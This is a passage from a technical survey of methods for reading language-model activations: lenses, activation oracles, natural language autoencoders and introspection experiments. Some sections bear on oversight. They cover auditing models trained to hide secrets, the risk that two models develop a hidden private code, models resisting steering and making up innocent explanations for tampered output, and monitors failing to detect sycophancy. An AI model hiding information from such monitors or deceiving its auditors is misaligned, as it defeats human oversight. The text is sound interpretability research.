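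A concept's appearance in the early layers could reflect an association between two words, such as "sushi" and "Japan", that the network doesn't use in answering. Blank and colleagues therefore removed the directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-step questions and measured the loss of accuracy. In nearly all the models they tested, removing the R-lens directions reduced accuracy more than removing those of the J-lens or the logit lens. When they intervened only in the first half of the layers, this held for all but two of the smaller models. So the networks use at least some of the content that can be read from their early layers. The R-lens had no advantage at finding intermediate concepts in the smallest models, and its advantage grew with model size.

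Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further refinement, the J++ lens. The J-lens gives every position in a text equal weight, even though some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also adopts the R-lens's backward calculation and filters out tokens that its developers consider spurious. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. But the learned weights and the filter give the reader more influence over which words appear, so it would be worth checking whether the gains carry over to kinds of reasoning that weren't used to build the lens.

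## Language models trained to describe activations

A lens gives a list of words without showing how they are related. A language model that takes an activation as input and describes it can express the relation in a sentence. Researchers call such a model a verbalizer.

### Patching an activation into another prompt

One of the first of these methods needs no training. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues copied an activation from one prompt into another that was designed to make the model write about it. Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model represents at the word "States" in a passage about the United States:

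1. Run the model on the passage and save the activation at "States" from some layer.
2. Run the model on a second prompt, "The largest city in x".
3. At a chosen layer, replace the activation at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue, and read what it writes.

If the model writes "New York City", the activation carried enough information to identify the United States. The second prompt doesn't mention the country, so nothing else from the passage can affect the answer. The logit lens is the special case of this method in which the saved activation goes straight to the last layer.

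The method can show how a model identifies what a name refers to across its layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wrote a second prompt that listed three names with descriptions and ended with "x", then inserted activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With activations from the first two layers, Vicuna 13B's output described a country in the United Kingdom. With those from layers 4 and 5, it described royal titles, and with those from layer 6, Diana herself. The model apparently combines the words of the name gradually, in layers where the logit lens mostly shows noise.

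They also compared the method with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The method was significantly more accurate on six of them. Given a company's name, for example, it identified the chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe. But the scoring favoured patching, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens for any choice of insertion layer, while each probe had one guess. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe.

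A more serious problem, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, is that the layers after the insertion can add information. For example, the activation at a company's name may identify only the company. If the prompt is about the company's chief executive, the later layers can retrieve the person's name and produce a correct answer that was not in the activation.

### Training a model to answer questions

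Training makes models better at interpreting activations inserted into them. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the target model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the target's activations. To obtain activations with known answers, they placed an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary message and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then inserted the target's activations into the decoder and trained it to give those answers.

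Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mixture of tasks, in the hope that they would learn to answer any question about an activation. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation v, followed by a question. At an early layer, the software adds v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

The oracle therefore receives the direction of v, rescaled to the length of h, but not the original length of v. The training set had about a million examples of three tasks:

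- answering the LatentQA questions about instructions
- answering yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting the 1 to 20 tokens that came before or after a sequence of activations

The last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. It also seems useful for training, since most scores improved when the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but devoted 60% of them to this task.

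Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In a test based on the game Taboo, the target model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracles did better than all the other methods tested, including those that only question the model. Karvonen and colleagues also noted that the oracles often guess without indicating uncertainty.

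### Recovering the text or supplying the answer

Suppose an oracle receives the activations for "The man with the children" and correctly answers that the subject is singular. It may have read the grammatical number directly from the activations, or it may have recovered the words and worked out the number from them, which is called text inversion. Training an oracle to predict nearby tokens teaches it to do this.

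In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that text inversion could explain many earlier results. They tested a language model on six kinds of factual question that researchers had used to evaluate verbalizers, giving it the input text instead of the activations. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as a LatentQA decoder with access to the activations. Ministral 8B averaged 68% with the text alone, compared with 61% with the activations.

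They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. Llama named a country's currency correctly 82% of the time, compared with 78% for the decoder reading the same layer. It did worse than the decoder at naming an athlete's sport (76% against 83%). A good score on questions like these shows that the activations preserve the input, but it's weak evidence that a verbalizer can report anything else about the target.

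A verbalizer can also answer from what it learned in its own training. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, then gave the verbalizer activations from prompts about those people. When each person's country was likely given their name, the verbalizer named it 72% of the time. When they shuffled the biographical facts among the people before training the target, accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbalizer's answers agreed better with the original facts than with what the target had learned. With invented names and countries, accuracy was zero.

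The most damaging result came from the reverse experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained the decoder on invented biographies that the target had never seen. A faithful decoder would have scored zero, since the target had no such facts to read. Theirs averaged 27% across six kinds of fact, compared with 24% when both models had learned the biographies. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but none came from the target's knowledge.

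Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the test with shuffled facts. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mixture for the open models, and was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but the facts may also be hard to find in the activations, since linear probes reached only about 25% on Li and colleagues' related dataset.

Taboo is better evidence that oracles can read something beyond the text. The secret word appears nowhere in the target's prompt or output, so an oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text. The oracle is also built from the original model, which never learned the fine-tuned target's secret word.

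### How to tell when an oracle is right

In 2026, Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles on tasks relevant to safety and found them hard to use. About half of the answers were too generic to check, and the oracles did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy, where a model favours the answer its user seems to want.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the sycophancy result to how it was measured. Oracles built from Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle was 50% accurate, but comparing its logits for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so it had extracted a useful signal that its written answers didn't show.

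The number of activations matters too. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last activation, and 2.10 when it was given the last 50. The model scored below 2.10 when asked the same question with the full text.

They released AObench, a set of tests designed to be hard to pass by text inversion, and used the same idea to create better training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts, then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first but might be answerable from the model's activations on that text. Replacing the LatentQA data with these questions raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score reached 0.435 when they also trained on text written by the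 target model, used activations from five layers instead of one, and injected them more strongly.

Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and put more weight on the oracles becoming less vague and less prone to invent details. The protection against text inversion also depends on Sonnet's judgement of what the first part gives away. A reader that is good at guessing how an argument continues might still answer without using anything else in the activations.

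Asking the same question several times can filter out wrong answers. In Bauer and colleagues' study, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time on Taboo. When they sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared several confidence measures on the same game. They tested four oracles, each on 6,000 combinations of secret word, prompt and question. The table gives accuracy when the oracle writes freely and when it scores a list of 20 candidate words. The last three columns give the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

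| Target model | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, list of 20 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, agreement of 20 samples | AUROC, score from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for judging whether an answer was correct. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between samples worked much better, and at a suitable sampling temperature it could serve as a rough probability that the answer was correct. Five labelled secret words were enough to choose that temperature.

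Scoring a list worked best because generic words such as "secret" and "password" no longer competed with the answer. When the written answer was wrong, scoring the list recovered the right word a third to a half of the time. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also distinguishes between a concept that is present and one that the oracle can put into words.

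An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend starting with the answers on which samples agree. But agreement can't reveal a bias that all the samples share. For example, an oracle that infers a person's country from their name will probably do so in every sample.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and for most of what a network represents, nobody knows the answers. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, instead judges a description by how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. It works in four steps:

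1. The software takes an activation h from a middle or late layer of the target model and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, a model with the same architecture as the target, receives h in place of one token's vector in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has the same architecture but stops at the layer that h came from, reads only z. A learned affine map turns its last activation into a prediction ĥ.
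4. The loss is the squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖².

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.80, and using the descriptions reduces it to 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as its reward, because a description is a series of discrete word choices and gradients don't pass through it. In the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training compares their errors. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.28, the average is 0.24, so training makes the first description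 more likely and the last less likely. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied a logarithm to the reward and added a penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting behaviour.

The verbalizer needs initial training because an unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation as a token. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to predict the activations from the lists. This warm start gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

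Opus wrote the summaries under instructions to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", although Opus saw only the text. The verbalizer therefore began by imitating another model's guesses about internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which is a good reason not to treat a description's psychological language as evidence in itself.

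Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Its verbalizer starts from LatentQA-style questions and the prediction of nearby tokens rather than from summaries. Its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A description can evidently identify an activation without describing its contents well.

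One trained autoencoder can also serve several related models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied autoencoders, without retraining them, to lightly fine-tuned versions of four target models. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest.

### Why accurate reconstruction does not make a description true

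The loss depends on the description only through the activation that the reconstructor predicts from it, so training doesn't check the description against the text or the target's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the reconstructor's own internal state comes from reading a description inside a fixed prompt, a very different situation from the one that produced the activation.

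The two models could in principle develop a private code, with wording that carries information a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

But a description can help with reconstruction even when its ordinary meaning is false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the source text identified Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then offered two other names. All three are wrong, but they would still indicate to a reconstructor that the text was revealing someone's real name,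 which may be most of the information required.

True information can also go unrewarded. If several activations are compatible with a description, the reconstructor does best by pointing towards their average, μ. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose the activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is zero, so the best achievable error is 2. Correctly describing the activation as "horizontal" rules out two of the four values, but the other two also average to zero, so the error is still 2 and including this fact does not improve the verbalizer's score.

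Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor a great deal. In three models, Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported claims. Flow-NLA still rewards whatever helps predict the activation, so it doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true either.

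Other results confirm that reconstruction accuracy does not determine how plausible a description is. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which different warm starts produced similar reconstruction accuracy, but the descriptions differed in plausibility. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions mentioned a plausible technique when Qwen3-8B solved a mathematics problem without written reasoning. The score rose early in training and later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving.

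Even an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth may matter a great deal. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature a network needs can account for very little of the variance, so a description could leave it out while barely lowering the FVE.

The descriptions can nevertheless contain information that is hard to get by asking the model directly. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text. This doesn't show whether the activations contained the answer or the verbalizer inferred it from other clues. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the clues were certainly in the text.

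### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

If a description captures something the target uses, editing the description should let us change the target's behaviour predictably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

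They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the real one:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. Once α reached 0.5, which means adding a vector half as long as the activation itself, "rabbit" disappeared. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, though the same replacement did work on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the planned rhyme.

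The experiment is weak evidence that a planned rhyme was present at the line break. The edited description contained the word "mouse" many times, so the edit may have just made that word more likely wherever it might fit. The experiment also validates only the part of the description that the researchers changed. The same description mentioned a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and someone in a white jacket painting in the summer, none of which was in the prompt.

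A second edit avoids promoting the answer directly. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward rule and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than a random vector of the same kind did, although the edit named no number. This is better evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. However, the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

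### Confabulation

The white jacket is a confabulation, a false but plausible claim. To find out how common confabulations are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the text. False claims were frequent, and their rate stayed roughly constant throughout training.

The descriptions' claims about a text's theme were more reliable than their claims about specific details, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. For example, the description of a text that drew on Korean historical records named a chronicle, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varied too much to reliably show whether any single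 claim was true.

These patterns suggest reading many descriptions for recurring themes and then checking those themes by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Well before the switch, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian and suggested that the user was a native speaker, but they almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to search for faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

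Lek and colleagues found a less encouraging trend when they repeated the training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text, but the share of unsupported or contradicted claims rose. They also examined Anthropic's four released autoencoders. The table shows how often a judge could use a description to pick the text's true continuation from ten options, and how much of the description the text did not support.

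| Target model | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The disagreement with the flat rate may come partly from what each group counted. Lek and colleagues included claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted claims that were verifiably false. They also studied different target models. By either measure, specific details in a description deserve little trust until they have been checked.

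Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a reward in the last 50 steps of training. A language model compared each description with the text, and the reward rose for claims it could verify and fell for claims it could refute. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

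A judge that sees only the text can't check a claim such as "the model suspects a trick", so this reward may not make such claims more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the confabulation figures don't cover these claims either. Auditors need a verbalizer most for claims of this kind, and the evidence for them has to be indirect. For instance, researchers can make a test more realistic and see whether the descriptions less often mention being tested.

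## Questions and injected signals that change what is being read

A verbalizer can misdescribe an activation even when it is given an exact copy of one the network computed. A readout can also accurately describe an activation that exists only because the researcher asked a question or injected a signal.

### Checking that a recording is accurate

In a study of unchosen paths, Sion checked the recordings in unusual detail. In each of 4,800 small symbolic worlds, the language model Gemma 4 31B read a set of rules and chose between actions A and B. At the last token before the answer, software saved 62 vectors of 5,376 numbers each, from successive stages of the network.

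One check repeated 20 of the runs, and all 20 results matched the originals bit for bit. This is evidence against random variation between runs, but the check would not detect a systematic mistake, such as saving the wrong token's vector every time.

The other check rebuilt the logits from the last saved vectors and compared them with the logits from the run. Sion required that the choice between A and B stay the same and that no logit in the vocabulary differ by more than 0.25. The largest difference in the development data was 0.205. This limit is much looser than the agreement to 0.00001 in the study of number preferences, probably because Gemma ran in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In that format, logits near 20 are rounded to multiples of 0.125. If two logits were each off by 0.25 in opposite directions, the odds between those tokens would change by 65%.

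Errors of this size can change which token ranks first when two tokens are almost tied. Sion's first run stopped because the rebuilt logits ranked a different token first, although the error was within the limit and the choice between A and B had not changed. Sion kept no activations from that run, changed the procedure to log near-ties, and started again.

Rebuilding the logits tests only the vectors at the end of the network, so it could miss a mislabelled middle layer. It also doesn't test the method used to read the vectors. Sion's first probe could not reliably identify even some states printed in the prompt, although the recordings had passed every check.

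### The question affects what the lens shows

The wording of a prompt can determine which concepts a reader finds in a recording of the network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They gave Claude the same short passage after asking it either to supply the next word or to name a property of the text, such as its tense or dialect. Supplying the next word also required sensitivity to that property. At every position in the passage, they then applied the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes the network more likely to produce.

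In one example, the passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. The passage was the same in both cases, so the question must have caused the difference. The model's next-word predictions were consistent with the property asked about every time, so it was using the information even when the lens didn't show the label.

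Gurnee and colleagues found the same thing in a larger test with eleven passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. To continue such a passage, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line.

| Task | Numbers in the lens, one passage | Answer | Answer after swapping counts in the forties for the sixties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | none | breaks the line at about the right column | unchanged |
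| Give the line's length | at 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the length | at more than 20 positions | F | S |

In the second and third tasks, the lens accurately showed what the model had made available for its answer. But a researcher who saw "forty" there would be wrong to conclude that the model uses this representation to break lines, because the swap left the line break unchanged.

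### Instructions to ignore something

Telling a model to think about a concept can put the concept into its activations, and so can telling it not to. Gurnee and colleagues had models copy an unrelated sentence while thinking about something else, such as citrus fruits or the value of 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" for citrus fruits, and "nine" followed by "seven" for the arithmetic. The target concept appeared far less often when models were told to ignore it than when they were told to think about it, but still more often than with no instruction, when it almost never appeared.

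*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published 2025) reports a similar result using a different method of reading activations. Lindsey instructed models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about a word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations aligned with a vector for that word. The alignment was weaker when models were told not to think about the word, but it remained above the baseline in every model tested.

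Much of this effect may come from mentioning the word at all. Gurnee and colleagues found that a bare mention could activate a concept almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. They also found that "Don't think about X" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did. An auditor who tells a model to disregard the possibility of a test may therefore find "test" in the lens only because the prompt mentioned it. The auditor needs to compare the result with that of a prompt that doesn't mention tests, and ideally also with that of one that mentions them in passing.

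### Asking afterwards

A question placed after a passage can lead the model to draw new conclusions, although it can't alter the activations already computed for that passage. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is", and a researcher then asks which noun is the subject. The model can correctly answer "man" by analyzing the grammar when asked, even if it originally chose "is" by a cruder rule, such as agreeing with the first noun. The correct answer therefore wouldn't show how the model chose the verb.

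Lindsey therefore doesn't count an answer as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output. For example, a model may realise that someone has jailbroken it by reading its own strange replies. Lindsey also requires that the answer be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, and come from some internal recognition of that state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the push may only have made that word more likely, without any such recognition. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence about whether models meet this last requirement.

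One of Lindsey's experiments tests whether a model's answer about its earlier output depends on its earlier activations. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, then asked whether the model had meant it. The model called the word an accident. When they also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the reply, it accepted the word as intentional. This second answer evidently drew on those activations as well as the text, but it was false because the researchers had written the word.

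Most models are poor at reporting this kind of tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed a word in a model's answer while the model was still writing it. All 19 models tested gave a lower probability to the text after the change. This is weak evidence that they detected tampering, since any out-of-place word can make what follows harder to predict. Almost none reported the tampering. When a model did mention something odd, it made up an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake by the user.

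### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey tested a model's self-reports against a known answer by adding a concept vector to its activations. The vectors came from "Tell me about [word]" prompts, a method Gurnee and colleagues later used too. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

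At the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials when nothing was injected. The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the response denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

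Telling the model about possible injections mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the rate of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Successful responses also included details that the experiment cannot check, such as descriptions of injected thoughts as "overly intense".

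Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with vectors from the Jacobian lens. They began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected an injected thought. Without any injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens while the model read the prompt. When they injected the vector for "lightning" during the prompt, the model named lightning at the right point in its answer and not before. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry lens content between positions reduced the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't reduce it.

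This is good evidence that the lens captures concepts a model can name later. But the answer apparently already said that something had been detected, so the experiment tests whether the model can name a concept, not whether it notices an injection. The wording of the question also matters, because a model that has to complete "the thought is about" will produce some word even when nobody has injected anything.

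### Noticing, naming and admitting

Other studies have run injection tests on open models, whose internal mechanisms researchers can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that noticing an injection and naming the injected concept depend on largely separate parts of Gemma 3 27B. Some features soon after the injection respond to unusual activations and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

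Training affects whether the model reports what it detects. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In another open model, OLMo, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. But assistant training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. Removing the direction associated with refusals made Gemma report far more of the real injections.

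In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier turn of the conversation, and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. The model almost always answered "no". But the logit lens showed that, after an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% near the end of the network, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Adding a document about how models might introspect made "yes" much more likely in the final answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document instead reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%.

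Free-form answers need a judge, and yes-or-no answers are vulnerable to bias. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided both problems by injecting a concept at one of ten labelled positions and asking the model to choose the position or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. They also swapped the outputs of attention heads between runs and found one group of heads that influences whether the model reports any position, and one or two later heads that help select which position it reports.

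Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, instead trained models to detect injections and tested them on new concepts.

| Study | Model | Success means | With injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | detected and named | about 20% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | detected | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | the same, refusal direction removed | detected | 63.8% | 7.3% |
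| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | probability of "yes" | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | the same, with document | probability of "yes" | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B | correct position | 66% | 12% |
| Zou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | correct position | 44% | 37% |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | detected | 95.5% | 0% |

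These rates aren't directly comparable. Zou and colleagues, for instance, kept only the concepts that models had located best in earlier trials, which probably raises their scores. Still, the table shows that a model's "no" is weak evidence that it has not detected anything, since changing the prompt or removing one direction can turn many of these answers into "yes".

### What a "yes" refers to

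Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that these reports may show only that the model detects something odd. In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh et al. therefore added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept.

Lindsey's basic result replicated in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, but both models also often labelled the obsession prompts as injections. Adding "the text was manipulated" as a third option didn't fix this. Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and it chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

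Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into an answer. For a readout, whether the report counts as introspection matters less than what one can infer from it. If a model answers "yes" both to an injection and to a strange prompt, one can't tell the cause from the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* does rule out the simplest version of the objection, that some vectors just push the model towards "yes". For 23% of the pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection whether the researchers added the difference between the two vectors or subtracted it, whereas a single direction that promotes "yes" could work only one way.

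### Models that counteract steering

A network can also react to an intervention without being asked about it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday topics while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, even though the steering continued.

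Llama restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Telling Llama to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7%.

The model seems to restart mostly because of what it reads in the text so far. When McKenzie and colleagues gave models an off-topic beginning, an unsteered model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for a steered one. But reading its own on-topic text explained only about half of the model's improvement after a restart, so some of its resistance to steering may be internal.

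Detecting steering doesn't necessarily help a model resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards chosen wrong answers to factual questions, and this worked more often on models they had trained to detect steering. The success rate rose from 21% to 35% for Qwen 2.5 32B and from 14% to 40% for Gemma 2 9B, partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, which counted as unsuccessful steering. Even without steering, the training raised Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%.

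These reactions complicate steering experiments, including those that steer a model away from the belief that it is being tested. Steering may have no lasting effect because the network used the direction and then corrected the result, much as later layers can compensate for a disabled component. When steering does change the output, the network may be responding partly to its unusual state and not to the concept. Measuring the first token, as Zou and colleagues did, at least rules out reactions to the model's own output.

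The usual control, a random vector of the same length, doesn't solve the second problem, because models detect random vectors much less readily than real concepts. In Lindsey's experiments, the model detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at several times the usual strength, and Zou and colleagues' models located random injections less often than chance. A better control would inject an unrelated concept that the model detects about as often as the one under study.

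## Readouts of a network whose goals bear on the answer

Training can make a network's outputs tend towards some outcome, such as pleasing whoever grades them, and that outcome may depend on what a readout reports. Training also shapes the reader, particularly one that starts as a copy of the network. These effects can distort a readout even when the recording is exact and the question is well worded.

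### The diamond in the vault

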